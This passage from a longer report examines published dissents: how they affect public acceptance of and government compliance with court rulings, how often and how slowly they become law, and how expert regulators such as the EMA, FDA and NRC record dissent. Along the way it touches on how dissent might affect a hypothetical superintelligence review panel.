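The two human rights courts deal with governments, but courts also depend on public opinion of their rulings. Early American research suggested that people did not care how judges had voted. A 1987 comparison of opinion polls before and after 18 Supreme Court rulings showed no benefit from unanimity, but only two of the 18 were unanimous. In 2005 the political scientists Gibson, Caldeira and Spence asked people about an imaginary dispute over the Florida ballots from the 2000 election. Telling them that the judges had split along party lines made little difference to whether they accepted the result, but many had probably made up their minds about those ballots years before.

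Zink, Spriggs and Scott (2009), in *Courting the Public*, got a different result with less familiar material. They had participants read mock newspaper stories about Supreme Court rulings on abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy, which described the Court as either unanimous or as closely divided as possible. Unanimity increased support on all three subjects. Accounts of the study differ on whether this was also true of people who had disagreed with the ruling beforehand, the group a court most needs to persuade. The participants were all political science undergraduates at one Californian university. The stories also reported whether the Court had followed or overturned a precedent, so students might have reacted more to the combination of a close vote and an overturned precedent than to the vote itself.

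Salamone's experiment had 600 participants from across the United States and varied only the vote and the direction of the ruling. Participants read that the Court had decided 9–0, 8–1 or 5–4, or read nothing about the vote. The rulings concerned same-sex unions, an employer's right to read text messages on company phones, and contract disputes. Participants who disagreed with a ruling then said whether they accepted it as final or wanted people to try to change it.

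The reported vote made no difference to acceptance of the ruling on same-sex unions, where most participants already held strong views. On contract disputes, which few people cared about, a large majority made opponents more willing to accept the ruling. On employee privacy, dissent made them more willing. Of the people who disliked that ruling, 46% accepted it when they read that the vote was 5–4, compared with 32% of those who read nothing about the vote. Those two groups had only 57 and 73 members, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Salamone's explanation is that a dissent shows the losing side that the court heard its argument.

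Bentsen (2019), in *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions*, repeated the experiment in Norway. The country's Supreme Court resisted publishing its judges' opinions for more than forty years, partly out of concern for its reputation, but has published them since 1863, and about one decision in five now has a dissent. Bentsen's 1,085 participants came from a panel chosen at random from the national population register. They judged imaginary rulings on the same question about company phones, on whether the children of illegal immigrants could stay if Norway deported their parents, and on whether neighbors must try mediation before going to court. For each ruling, participants learned that the vote was unanimous or 3–2, or learned nothing about it.

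Dissent did not reduce acceptance of any ruling. On the children of immigrants, the most divisive subject, it raised acceptance by 9% compared with giving no information about the vote, and it did so among people on both sides. The smaller gains on the other two subjects could have been due to chance, as could the gains from unanimity, which were about 5% on immigration and on neighbors' disputes. Bentsen compared each version with the one that did not mention the vote, so his results are good evidence that dissent did no harm but weaker evidence that it worked better than unanimity.

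In Bentsen's experiment, people's prior views on the issue and their opinion of the Court mattered far more than the vote. People who had disagreed beforehand were 53% less likely to accept the immigration ruling than people who had agreed, and the gap was even wider for the other two rulings. Among opponents of the immigration ruling, acceptance was almost 50% higher for those who thought most highly of the Court than for those who thought least of it. An established court can draw on that trust when it publishes an unpopular split decision. Norwegians trust their legal system a good deal, but nobody has yet had a chance to form an opinion of a panel on superintelligence.

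These experiments also leave out some of the ways in which dissent reaches the public. Participants read only a sentence or two and didn't hear anyone quote the dissent. Newspapers give divided rulings more space. After adjusting for the subject of the case and how much attention it already had, a 5–4 ruling by the US Supreme Court between the 1994 and 2004 terms was expected to receive 2.15 editorials across 23 newspapers, compared with 1.22 for an 8–1 ruling. The gap was wider for hostile editorials, which were about five times as numerous after a 5–4 ruling as after an 8–1 ruling.

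*Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) illustrates the pattern. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a city could take private homes, with compensation, and hand the land to developers. Before the ruling, the *New York Times* had mostly covered the dispute as local news, and most legal scholars had expected the city to win. Afterward, 15 of the 23 papers published editorials about it, 13 of them critical. Some of that anger was about people losing their homes, which would also have happened under a unanimous ruling. Even so, a reader who heard about *Kelo* only because the justices had split differs from a participant in an experiment, who reads about every ruling whatever the vote.

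### Dunoff and Pollack's comparison

The statistics on governments suggest that dissent does some harm, and the surveys are mixed. In *The Road Not Taken*, Dunoff and Pollack (2022) compare the ICJ, the Strasbourg court and the CJEU, and conclude that the main claims about dissent at international courts are mistaken. They think both sides of the debate have been asking the wrong question. They use "dissent" for every separate opinion, including concurrences, so their conclusions cover more than the opinions of outvoted judges.

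They found that individual dissents have little systematic effect on legitimacy, meaning people's belief that an institution has a right to rule, but that patterns of dissent that suggest bias do affect it. On this view, one strongly worded dissent would do a court little damage, but the court would suffer if its judges kept voting for the countries that had sent them. They also returned to the point in *The Judicial Trilemma* that the effect of dissent on independence depends on judges' terms of office. They found that dissents help to develop the law, but saw little evidence that today's dissents at these courts turn into later majority rulings.

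They interviewed sixteen current and former judges, eight from each European court, and studied particular disputes, including *Hirst*. For *Hirst*, they checked whether 28 news articles from the weeks after the judgment mentioned the split or quoted the dissent. They also cite three legal articles on the long British dispute that followed. Two never mention the dissents, and the third mentions the vote once without discussing the dissenters' arguments.

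Both pairs of researchers discuss *Hirst*. Naurin and Stiansen point to Lord Scott, a member of the House of Lords, who cited the dissent as a reason not to comply. Dunoff and Pollack point to commentators who could explain the whole dispute without the dissent. Both pairs can be right, because a politician who already opposes a ruling will use whatever argument is available. If all seventeen judges had agreed, Lord Scott would have had no dissent to cite, but British politicians who did not want prisoners to vote would have had other objections.

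### How to reconcile the findings

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Dunoff and Pollack studied the standing of whole courts, which changes slowly. Naurin and Stiansen studied what governments did after particular rulings, and the survey researchers asked bystanders whether they accepted a ruling. A dissent could leave a court's reputation intact and still help a reluctant ministry put off an expensive reform for five months. Bystanders may also take a dissent as a sign that the process was fair, while the government that lost the case uses it to avoid paying.

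Dunoff and Pollack's point about bias may also explain the gap between the two human rights courts. In the Inter-American data, where dissent went with much lower compliance, most of the dissenters were judges appointed by the losing state, a pattern that suggests bias. In Strasbourg, other judges wrote most of the dissents, and the delays were modest. This explanation is incomplete. A dissent that looks partisan ought to be less useful to the government quoting it, and leaving out the national judge in Strasbourg made the delay longer. The Inter-American gap may also look large because it comes from so few judgments.

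The obvious way to test whether published dissents reduce compliance is to find cases where chance helped decide whether anyone dissented. In Strasbourg, rotation and lottery select most of the judges who hear a case, and some judges write separately much more often than others. Naurin and Stiansen tried to use this, but the judges' past habits did not predict dissent well enough to give a reliable answer. Ten more years of judgments might help. Even with more data, a judge who often dissents can also make the majority narrow its ruling before publication, as Brandeis did. Governments may find a narrower ruling easier to obey, so such a judge could increase compliance by changing the majority's ruling, even if her published dissents reduced it.

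An experiment on officials would avoid that problem. Dunoff and Pollack knew of no survey experiments on dissent at international courts, and the national ones asked members of the public, who do not have to carry out the rulings. Researchers could give civil servants and legislators a series of rulings from an invented court, identical except for the dissents. One group would read unanimous rulings, another rulings with dissents from judges of varied nationality, and a third rulings in which judges always dissented in favor of their own countries. Each official would recommend complying, delaying or contesting the ruling. If Naurin and Stiansen are right, the second group should recommend more delay than the first. If Dunoff and Pollack are right, only the third group should lose much respect for the court.

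### Prohibitions and permissions

The effect of a dissent depends on whether the ruling forbids something or allows it. The human rights rulings in Naurin and Stiansen's data mostly require a government to stop doing something or to repair the harm. If dissent weakens such a ruling, the conduct the majority condemned lasts longer. *Kelo* instead allowed cities to do something they wanted to do. In 2006 voters in eight states approved limits on that power, so the doubts around the ruling led to less of the conduct it allowed.

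If a panel on superintelligence refused to certify a project and two members dissented because they thought it was safe, a company or government that wanted to go ahead could quote them, much as Lord Scott quoted the Strasbourg dissenters. If the panel approved the project and two members dissented because they thought it was dangerous, foreign governments, insurers and legislators could quote them as a reason to hold it back. Someone who thinks a wrong approval would be far worse than a wrong refusal should therefore worry more about dissents from refusals.

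A dissent probably weakens a refusal more than an approval. A refusal works only if the people with the strongest motive to ignore it obey, and a dissent gives them an excuse not to. An approval lets a company do what it already wants to do, so a dissent can slow the company down only by persuading someone else who has the power to intervene. Unless the law gave the dissent legal effect, as Canada's Criminal Code does when a judge dissents on a question of law, the company could start work the same day.

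## How often dissents become law, and how long it takes

A dissent that changes nothing when the court publishes it may still persuade a later court, as Charles Evans Hughes hoped. Law students learn about the dissents that did so and rarely hear about the thousands that had no such effect, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how often dissents persuade later courts.

### Three routes from dissent to law

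A dissent most clearly becomes law when the court later overrules the decision. In *Betts v. Brady* (1942), the US Supreme Court held that states did not have to provide a lawyer for every defendant who could not afford one, and Justice Hugo Black dissented. Black wrote the Court's opinion in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), which overruled *Betts*.

A change in the law is harder to date when a court narrows a precedent gradually, by repeatedly finding that it does not cover the case at hand. *Betts* entitled defendants to a lawyer only in "special circumstances". In *Gideon*, another justice wrote that he had found no case after 1950 in which the Court had ruled against a defendant because such circumstances were missing. The Court had therefore been reaching Black's result for more than a decade before it adopted his rule.

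Legislators can also adopt a dissent, as Congress did with the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009. To reverse a constitutional ruling, they usually need an amendment, which is rare. The Fourteenth Amendment made black Americans citizens in 1868, eleven years after Benjamin Curtis dissented in *Dred Scott*, but the Civil War contributed much more to that change than his dissent did.

The first route is easier for dissents below the top court, because a higher court can adopt them without overruling itself. In the English case *Candler v Crane, Christmas & Co* (1951), an investor put £2,000 into a company after reading accounts that its accountants had prepared carelessly. He lost the money and sued the accountants, though he had no contract with them. Two judges in the Court of Appeal held that they owed him nothing. The third, Alfred Denning, would have held them liable because they knew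 he would rely on the accounts for that investment. In 1963 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed with him in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* that careless statements can make someone liable without a contract.

| Ruling | Main dissenter | Change in the law | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), racial segregation | John Marshall Harlan | *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) | 58 |
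| *Roe v. Wade* (1973), abortion | Byron White, William Rehnquist | *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) | 49 |
| *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), wiretapping | Louis Brandeis | *Katz v. United States* (1967) | 39 |
| *Betts v. Brady* (1942), defense lawyers | Hugo Black | *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) | 21 |
| *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), gay sex | Harry Blackmun, John Paul Stevens | *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) | 17 |
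| *Candler v Crane, Christmas* (1951), careless accounts | Alfred Denning | *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) | 12 |
| *Minersville v. Gobitis* (1940), saluting the flag | Harlan Stone | *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943) | 3 |
| *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), unequal pay | Ruth Bader Ginsburg | Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act (2009) | 2 |

The median wait in the table is 19 years, but the table has only eight well-known cases, and a different selection would change the figure. The figure also depends on which event is counted as the end of the wait. *Olmstead* let federal agents tap telephones without a warrant. In 1934 Congress made it unlawful to intercept and disclose telephone calls, and in 1937 the Court held that the statute barred wiretap evidence from federal trials. Brandeis's side had won much of what it wanted within nine years, although the constitutional rule took 39.

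### The flag salute, 1940 to 1943

Many things changed at once in the fastest overruling in the table. A school district in Minersville, Pennsylvania, expelled two Jehovah's Witness children who refused to salute the flag because they regarded the salute as idolatry. In June 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the expulsion eight to one. Felix Frankfurter wrote for the majority that judges should not second-guess a school board about how to encourage national unity. Stone dissented, arguing that the government may not force children to profess what they do not believe. He added that leaving a small, unpopular minority to the mercy of legislators meant giving up its constitutional protection.

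Mobs attacked Jehovah's Witnesses in many American towns in the following weeks. In 1942 Black, William O. Douglas and Frank Murphy, who had all voted with Frankfurter, announced in a dissent in another case about the Witnesses that they now thought *Gobitis* was wrong. By then Stone was chief justice and two members of the 1940 majority had retired. A federal court in West Virginia noted that four of the seven remaining justices had publicly rejected *Gobitis* and declined to follow the precedent. The Supreme Court affirmed that decision in June 1943, by six votes to three.

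Robert Jackson, a new justice, wrote the opinion. He took Stone's central idea, that the Bill of Rights puts some liberties beyond the reach of a majority, but he relied less on religion than on free speech, so the ruling protected every child who objected. The country had also changed. Americans were at war with Germany, and the outstretched-arm salute used in schools looked uncomfortably like the Nazi one. In December 1942 Congress had passed a law saying that civilians could show full respect for the flag by standing at attention.

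The two new justices and Stone made only three votes, so the majority depended on the three justices who had changed their minds. Those three could read Stone's dissent in 1940 and still voted against him. His argument may have prepared them to see the case differently, but it probably took the violence to persuade them.

### From *Bowers* to *Lawrence*

*Bowers v. Hardwick* upheld, by five votes to four, a Georgia law that made gay sex a crime. Lewis Powell cast the deciding vote. He had first sided with the four who dissented, then changed his mind within days. In 1990, after retiring, he said that he had probably made a mistake and that, on rereading the opinions, he thought the dissent had the better argument. This is unusually direct evidence that a published dissent persuaded a judge, though too late to affect his vote.

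Anthony Kennedy, who had taken Powell's seat, wrote the majority opinion when the Court overruled *Bowers* in *Lawrence v. Texas*. He quoted Stevens's dissenting arguments that a majority's long-standing moral disapproval of a practice does not justify a law against it, and that the Constitution protects the intimate choices of unmarried as well as married people. He wrote that Stevens's analysis should have controlled *Bowers* and "should control here". Blackmun's principal dissent in 1986 had the support of all four dissenters, but Kennedy drew on Stevens's shorter one, which stayed closer to the Court's earlier cases on contraception.

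Only three justices from the *Bowers* Court were still serving in 2003. One of them, Sandra Day O'Connor, had voted with the 1986 majority and declined to overrule *Bowers*. She voted against the Texas law on the narrower ground that it applied only to same-sex couples. Kennedy also noted that the number of states with laws against the conduct had fallen from 25 to 13 since *Bowers*, and that the European Court of Human Rights had decided the same question the other way. The five justices who overruled *Bowers* would very probably have done so without Stevens's dissent, but it gave Kennedy a ready-made argument and proof that the argument had been available in 1986.

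### Foreseeing a change and causing it

Stevens influenced at least the wording of the later ruling. There is less evidence that Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* influenced the text of *Brown*, although it is the most famous dissent in American law. Harlan wrote that "our Constitution is color-blind" and predicted that the decision would do as much harm as *Dred Scott*. Chief Justice Earl Warren did not cite him in *Brown*, relying instead on the importance of schooling in modern life and on psychologists' findings about the harm segregation did to children. The Court had also prepared the way with rulings in 1938 and 1950 that ordered states to admit black students to law and graduate schools.

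Harlan may still have influenced *Brown* through the lawyers, without leaving any trace in the opinion. Constance Baker Motley, who worked with Thurgood Marshall on the campaign against segregation, recalled that Marshall read passages of the dissent aloud when he was discouraged, and that the team quoted it in its major briefs. But the campaign also had a constitutional text, evidence about particular schools and a generation of new judges, and it would very likely have succeeded even if Harlan had not dissented in 1896.

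Three questions help to show whether a dissent influenced the later law or only anticipated it. Did the later judges use the dissenter's reasoning, or only reach the same result? Did anyone who had rejected the argument change sides? Would new appointments have produced the change anyway? Denning's dissent is the strongest example on the first question, because the Lords in *Hedley Byrne* expressly preferred his reasoning to the majority's. *Barnette* is the strongest on the second, because three justices changed sides. The third question weakens the case for White's influence on *Dobbs*. Justice Samuel Alito quoted White's description of *Roe* as an "exercise of raw judicial power", but presidents had spent decades choosing justices whom they expected to oppose *Roe*, and those justices did not need White's dissent to conclude that it was wrong.

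A dissent can still be useful for its foresight. Brandeis warned in his 1928 *Olmstead* dissent that the government might one day reproduce a person's private papers in court without taking them from the drawer. Nobody could do that at the time, but readers could have learned from him where the majority's reasoning would lead.

### The rulings of June 2026

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had let Congress protect the commissioners from dismissal without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Antonin Scalia's lone dissent from *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), in which the Court had upheld similar protection for an independent prosecutor. Scalia had argued that the Constitution gives the president all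 of the executive power, so Congress cannot put any of it outside his control. The majority adopted much the same premise 38 years later.

This only partly vindicates Scalia. Roberts quoted his remark that the *Morrison* majority had swept *Humphrey's* "into the dustbin of repudiated constitutional principles", but he used it as evidence against *Humphrey's* and did not overrule *Morrison*. He also relied on the *Morrison* majority's concession that the commission already held some executive power in 1935. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, read *Morrison* as applying and expanding *Humphrey's*. Roberts traced his own view to the 1926 ruling in *Myers v. United States* and a decision of the First Congress in 1789, and he cited later rulings that had refused to extend *Humphrey's*. Scalia's dissent was one of many sources Roberts drew on, and the Court would probably have ruled the same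 way without it.

Nobody dissented from *Humphrey's* in 1935, so the Court had no dissent to revive. The justices instead used objections that judges had raised in other cases, including a 1952 dissent in which Jackson called the word "quasi" a cover for the Court's confusion. The Court did the same in 2024 when it overruled *Chevron*, a unanimous 1984 ruling on how far judges should defer to government agencies. A court can therefore correct a mistake without a dissent from the original case, though later judges have to work out the objections themselves.

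The history of presidential dismissals also shows that a dissent can become law and later be rejected again. Three justices, including Brandeis and Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissented from *Myers* in 1926. The Court adopted much of their position nine years later in *Humphrey's*, then rejected it after another 91 years in *Slaughter*. Vindication does not prove that a dissenter was right, since the later decision may be the mistaken one.

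A long wait also makes a correction more disruptive. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that courts at first applied *Humphrey's* broadly to protect members of other boards. A committee appointed by President Franklin Roosevelt had already counted a dozen independent agencies in 1937. In his *Slaughter* concurrence, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given such agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would come to control them. He could not be sure, and Congress cannot easily take the power back.

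A ruling a day later is a better example of a dissenter getting the result he wanted. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits*, the Court ended federal limits on how much a political committee can spend in coordination with its candidates. It had upheld such limits for political parties in 2001 by five votes to four. Clarence Thomas wrote the 2001 dissent, arguing that the limits violated free speech, and he was still on the Court 25 years later.

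### How often judges cite dissents

A study of how often dissents matter has to start with ordinary ones. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) does this by counting citations. It covers 446 US Supreme Court opinions from the terms that began in 1963, 1980 and 1990, of which 266 had at least one dissent, and a random sample of 1,025 published federal appeals court opinions from 1989 to 1991, of which 80 did. Judges rarely cite an opinion for the first time after twenty years, so the citation record for the appeals courts was nearly complete.

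| Opinions in cases with a dissent | Average citations to the majority | Average citations to the dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court cases with one dissent, cited by the Supreme Court | 7.81 | 0.24 |
| Supreme Court cases with one dissent, cited by courts of appeals | 144.96 | 1.54 |
| Appeals cases, cited within the same circuit | 13.19 | 0.14 |
| Appeals cases, cited in other circuits | 5.34 | 0.14 |

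The Supreme Court never cited 175 of the 206 dissents that were the only one in their case. For 38 of the 60 cases with two or more dissents, it never cited any of them. Overall, the Court never cited a dissent from 80% of the divided cases. In the appeals courts, 72 of the 80 dissents were never cited by their own circuit.

Majority opinions will always collect more citations, because they are precedents and dissents are not. The comparison is especially unfair in the lower courts, which are bound by precedent. The low counts in the Supreme Court are more informative, because the justices may cite whatever they like. Citation counts also miss some kinds of influence, such as Motley and Marshall quoting Harlan in briefs, or a dissent leading Congress to change a statute.

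Appeals judges cited Supreme Court dissents more often when more justices had joined them and when the majority had mentioned them in its opinion. Both patterns could reflect the importance of the case, although Epstein and colleagues controlled for how often judges cited the majority opinion. Neither factor made a reliable difference to how often the Supreme Court itself cited a dissent.

Dissents in the courts of appeals may do more by attracting the Supreme Court's attention than by persuading other appeals judges. The same study compared 650 petitions that the Court granted between 1986 and 1993 with a random sample of 705 that it denied. The estimated chance that the Court would hear a case was 1.7% when the appeals panel was unanimous and 9.0% when a judge dissented. These estimates do not control for other reasons to take a case, such as a conflict between circuits, but Epstein and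 colleagues cite studies that did and reached similar results.

### Dissent aversion

If so few dissents have any effect, why do judges write them, and how often do they decide not to? Posner called the reluctance to dissent "dissent aversion". In the model he built with two co-authors, a judge who disagrees with her colleagues weighs the drawbacks of dissenting against the benefits. She has to write an extra opinion, and her colleagues may resent having to answer it. The benefits are a chance to influence the law, a better reputation and the satisfaction of speaking her mind.

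An example from the study shows how much disagreement this could hide. Suppose a court has five judges appointed by Republican presidents and seven appointed by Democrats, and hears cases in random panels of three. Republican appointees favor the conservative side in 70% of cases and Democratic appointees in 30%, so the two groups disagree in 40% of cases. A judge dissents only when she sits with two appointees of the other party, and then in only a quarter of the cases where she disagrees with them. On these assumptions, about 8% of cases have a dissent. If she dissented whenever she disagreed, about 32% would.

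The actual rate in the sample of published appeals rulings was also about 8%. That match does not prove that judges keep quiet three times out of four, because the researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the model. The comparison between courts is better evidence. At least one justice dissents in roughly 60% of Supreme Court cases, and a larger bench explains only part of the difference. If each of *n* judges independently has a probability *p* of voting for one side, and a judge who disagrees dissents with probability *d*, the chance of a dissent is:

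*d* × [1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The terms inside the brackets give the chance that the judges disagree. If *p* is 0.7, that chance is 63% with three judges and 96% with nine. In versions of the model where judges have different politics, a bench of nine produces about twice as many dissents as a bench of three. The real ratio is more like seven or eight to one. Supreme Court cases are harder and more political, which must explain some of the gap, but appeals judges also seem more likely to disagree without dissenting.

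Heavier workloads appear to be one reason for lower dissent rates. Across the twelve regional circuits between 1990 and 2006, a 10% heavier caseload per judge was associated with a dissent rate about 7% lower. Epstein and colleagues also expected judges on small courts to dissent less, because they sit with the same colleagues more often. When Congress divided the large Fifth Circuit in two in the early 1980s, the dissent rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, as predicted, but they attributed the fall to a rising caseload.

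Dissent also makes work for the majority. In the courts of appeals, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words when a judge dissented and 3,354 when nobody did. After adjustments for the court, the subject, the caseload and whether the panel reversed the decision below, a dissent was still associated with about 1,380 extra words. At the Supreme Court, a single dissent was associated with about 1,000 extra words in signed opinions if the majority mentioned the dissent, but only 277 if it did not, an increase small enough to be due to chance. This pattern is consistent with much of the extra length being a reply to the dissent. Epstein and colleagues treat the extra words as a burden that dissenters impose on their colleagues, but defenders of dissent would count at least some of them as a benefit.

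Dissent aversion means that published dissents are not a fair sample of judges' objections. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the published ones tend to be weaker, even though judges might be expected to let minor complaints go. A judge who can show that her colleagues have misread the record or a precedent will usually win them over before publication, because they do not want her dissent to embarrass them. Published dissents are therefore more likely to come from judges who lacked such evidence, which may be why judges so rarely cite dissents. This fits Brandeis, who won changes from his colleagues with dissents he never published. This account explains less about cases that depend on values, where neither side can prove the other wrong. Harlan, Stone and Stevens all dissented in such cases.

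Judges who change their votes usually move toward the majority. Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck found that at least one justice changed sides in 36.6% of Supreme Court cases between 1969 and 1985. Justice White joined the majority 22.5% of the time when he had first voted with the minority, but left it only 3.3% of the time when he had first voted with the majority. Some switches to the majority must reflect honest persuasion, but each also removed a possible dissent.

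### The selection problem

People remember the dissents in the table because they later became law, so the table can't show how likely a dissent is to succeed. A fair test would take every dissent from a given year and track whether each one became law.

A dissent is unlikely to become law. The three Supreme Court terms that Epstein and colleagues studied produced 266 divided cases, or about 89 a term. In the second half of the 20th century, the Court overruled only two or three of its own precedents in an average term. If those rates had held for long enough, roughly 3% of divided rulings would eventually have been overruled. Including dissents that prevailed through narrowing or legislation would raise this estimate, while excluding overruled unanimous decisions such as *Humphrey's* would lower it. Dissents from recent terms have also had less time to succeed. Even if the true figure were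 three times as high, more than nine out of ten divided rulings would survive.

Many dissents that seemed weighty at the time never became law. In 1937 four justices dissented when the Court upheld a minimum wage for women, and the Court has never returned to their view that such laws violate the freedom of contract. In 1964 Justice Harlan, grandson of the *Plessy* dissenter, alone rejected the requirement that the seats in each house of a state legislature represent equal numbers of people, a rule that is still law. In 1966 he and White dissented from *Miranda v. Arizona*, which requires police to warn suspects of their rights, and White predicted that the ruling would put killers back on the streets. In 2000 the Court reaffirmed *Miranda* by seven votes to two, in an opinion by Rehnquist, who had long criticized it.

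The elder Harlan's record is just as mixed. In 1898, two years after *Plessy*, the Court held in *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* that a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents was an American citizen. Harlan joined Chief Justice Melville Fuller's dissent. Harlan's view in *Plessy* eventually won, but the dissent he joined in *Wong Kim Ark* has not. The Court followed *Wong Kim Ark* on June 30, 2026, when it rejected President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States.

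Thomas wrote a 91-page dissent from that ruling, and WVPE's *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship on constitutional grounds* (2026) reports that he doubted the majority's opinion would last. If a later Court overrules it, Fuller and Harlan will have waited at least 128 years for their dissent to become law, and lists of vindicated dissents will probably start to include theirs.

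## Written dissents in expert safety rulings outside the courts

Dissents by experts who rule on a drug, a reactor or a rocket should be easier to check than judicial ones. These experts answer questions of fact and risk, so trials and accidents can eventually show which side was closer to the truth. A later court can adopt a dissent, but it cannot measure whether the dissenter was right. Evidence on an expert dissent can still take a decade to arrive, and sometimes it never settles the matter.

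Several regulators let experts record a disagreement under their own names, but few require anyone to answer it. The table includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors there.

| Body | Who may dissent | Signed | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency, medicines committee | Any outvoted member | Yes | None |
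| FDA outside advisory committees | Any voting member, aloud at a public meeting | Yes, by name in the transcript | None |
| FDA staff | Scientists who worked on a decision, by internal appeal | Yes | A senior official must rule on the appeal |
| NRC | Any commissioner | Yes | None, though the majority may answer in its order |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC | Any member, in comments attached to the committee's letter | Yes | None, though NRC staff usually answer the letter |

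### Divergent positions at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency's medicines committee weighs the benefits and risks of a new drug and sends its opinion to the European Commission, which makes the legal decision and nearly always follows the advice. Each EU country nominates one member, as do Iceland and Norway, and the committee can add up to five more for their expertise.

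EU law tells the European Medicines Agency's committee on human medicines to try for a scientific consensus. If it fails, its opinion must contain the majority's position and any "divergent positions", with the grounds for each. Because these dissents are part of the opinion, the Commission sees both sides when it decides. The agency also includes the dissenters' names and reasons in its public assessment of the drug. EU legislators wanted this committee's scientific disagreements published, whereas the German commission of 1875 thought that courts should not provoke scientific discussion.

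Governments nominate the members for renewable three-year terms and the dissents are signed, so Dunoff and Pollack's theory suggests that the members' independence is at risk. The risk is probably smaller than at a court that hears disputes between states, since few governments care much about one foreign company's drug. It would be larger if the manufacturer were a major employer in the member's home country.

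In December 2014 the committee recommended, by a majority vote, Mysimba, a weight-loss pill that combines an antidepressant with a drug for alcohol and opioid dependence. France opposed it because its regulators thought the weight loss too modest to justify the possible psychiatric, neurological and heart risks. Researchers were already testing the drug's effect on the heart in a trial of about 8,900 people. In March 2015 the manufacturer, Orexigen, disclosed favorable early results, and the trial ended before it could give a reliable answer. The Commission approved the drug, also in March.

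The agency reopened the question in September 2023. In March 2025 it concluded that the drug's benefits still outweighed its risks, but that nobody had established its safety for the heart beyond twelve months of use. It told doctors to review patients every year and to stop treatment if a patient had not kept off at least 5% of their starting weight. More than ten years after the vote, evidence had neither confirmed nor dispelled the worry about the heart. The dissenters had correctly identified the missing evidence, and the committee eventually acted on the same gap, though there is no sign that the 2014 dissent prompted the review.

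### Dissents over American drugs

A minority can also worry about a danger that turns out not to exist. Bedaquiline was the first new type of tuberculosis drug in about forty years. In its main trial, 10 of the 79 patients who took it died, compared with 2 of the 81 who took a placebo, and nobody could explain the difference. In November 2012 an FDA advisory committee voted 18–0 that the drug worked, based on how well it cleared bacteria from sputum, but only 11–7 that the company had shown it to be safe. The FDA approved it a month later with the agency's strongest warning.

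In 2018, Kathryn Schnippel and colleagues examined the records of almost 20,000 South African patients and found that those who had taken bedaquiline were much less likely to have died. The World Health Organization made it a core treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis the same year. If the seven dissenters had prevailed, many patients would have waited longer for a drug that saved lives. But the committee was voting on the 2012 data, and "not yet shown to be safe" was a reasonable reading of a small trial with five times as many deaths in the treated group.

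FDA scientists have a more formal procedure for dissent. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug center, decided to approve eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Patients make almost none of a protein called dystrophin. In the key measurement, the average level in twelve boys rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of normal after 48 weeks. Ellis Unger, who headed the office that reviewed the drug, appealed. He argued that such a small rise was unlikely to help anyone, and called the drug "a scientifically elegant placebo".

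The FDA commissioner, Robert Califf, answered in writing that he would defer to Woodcock's judgment. The agency approved eteplirsen that September and released the memoranda from both sides. Unger's appeal did not change the outcome, and in the reply Unger was owed, Califf mostly decided whose judgment would count. Unger's objection has held up reasonably well. The manufacturer, Sarepta, missed its deadline for a trial to confirm that the drug helps patients, and the European Medicines Agency refused to recommend it in 2018, though American doctors were still prescribing it at the end of 2025.

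### Jaczko's dissent on the Vogtle reactors

On February 9, 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted four to one to authorize two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first approval to build a reactor in the United States since 1978. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented.

Eleven months earlier, a tsunami had cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors had melted down. NRC staff had drawn up a list of safety improvements, but the Commission had not yet made them binding. Jaczko wanted the license to oblige the operator to complete every required Fukushima improvement before the Vogtle reactors could run. Without that condition, he wrote, he could not support a license issued "as if Fukushima had never happened". The other four commissioners considered the condition unnecessary because the NRC could impose new requirements on any plant, including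 Vogtle, once it had decided what they should be.

All five commissioners expected Vogtle to meet new standards. They disagreed about whether to make this a condition of the license before anyone knew exactly what the standards would require, which made the dissent unusually easy to check.

On March 12 the NRC ordered nuclear plants to keep equipment ready that could cool the reactor and the stored fuel if an extreme event knocked out the power. Plants also had to install reliable water-level gauges in the fuel pools. The orders covered the new Vogtle reactors, which had to comply before loading their first fuel. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected environmental groups' challenge to the Vogtle license. The reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024.

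On Vogtle itself, events mostly favored the majority, since the agency did impose the main requirements without Jaczko's condition. He also worried more broadly that improvements the agency had promised might never become binding, and it is harder to say he was wrong about that. In January 2019, years after he had left, the Commission turned the orders into a permanent rule but voted three to two to drop a provision its staff had drafted. The provision would have made plants protect their emergency equipment against the newly calculated risks of floods and earthquakes.

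Anyone who knew about his conflicts with his four colleagues could also take his dissent for another quarrel. They had complained to the White House in October 2011 about how he treated them and the staff, and he announced his resignation in May 2012. But he had asked for one specific condition, which a reader could assess without having any opinion of him.

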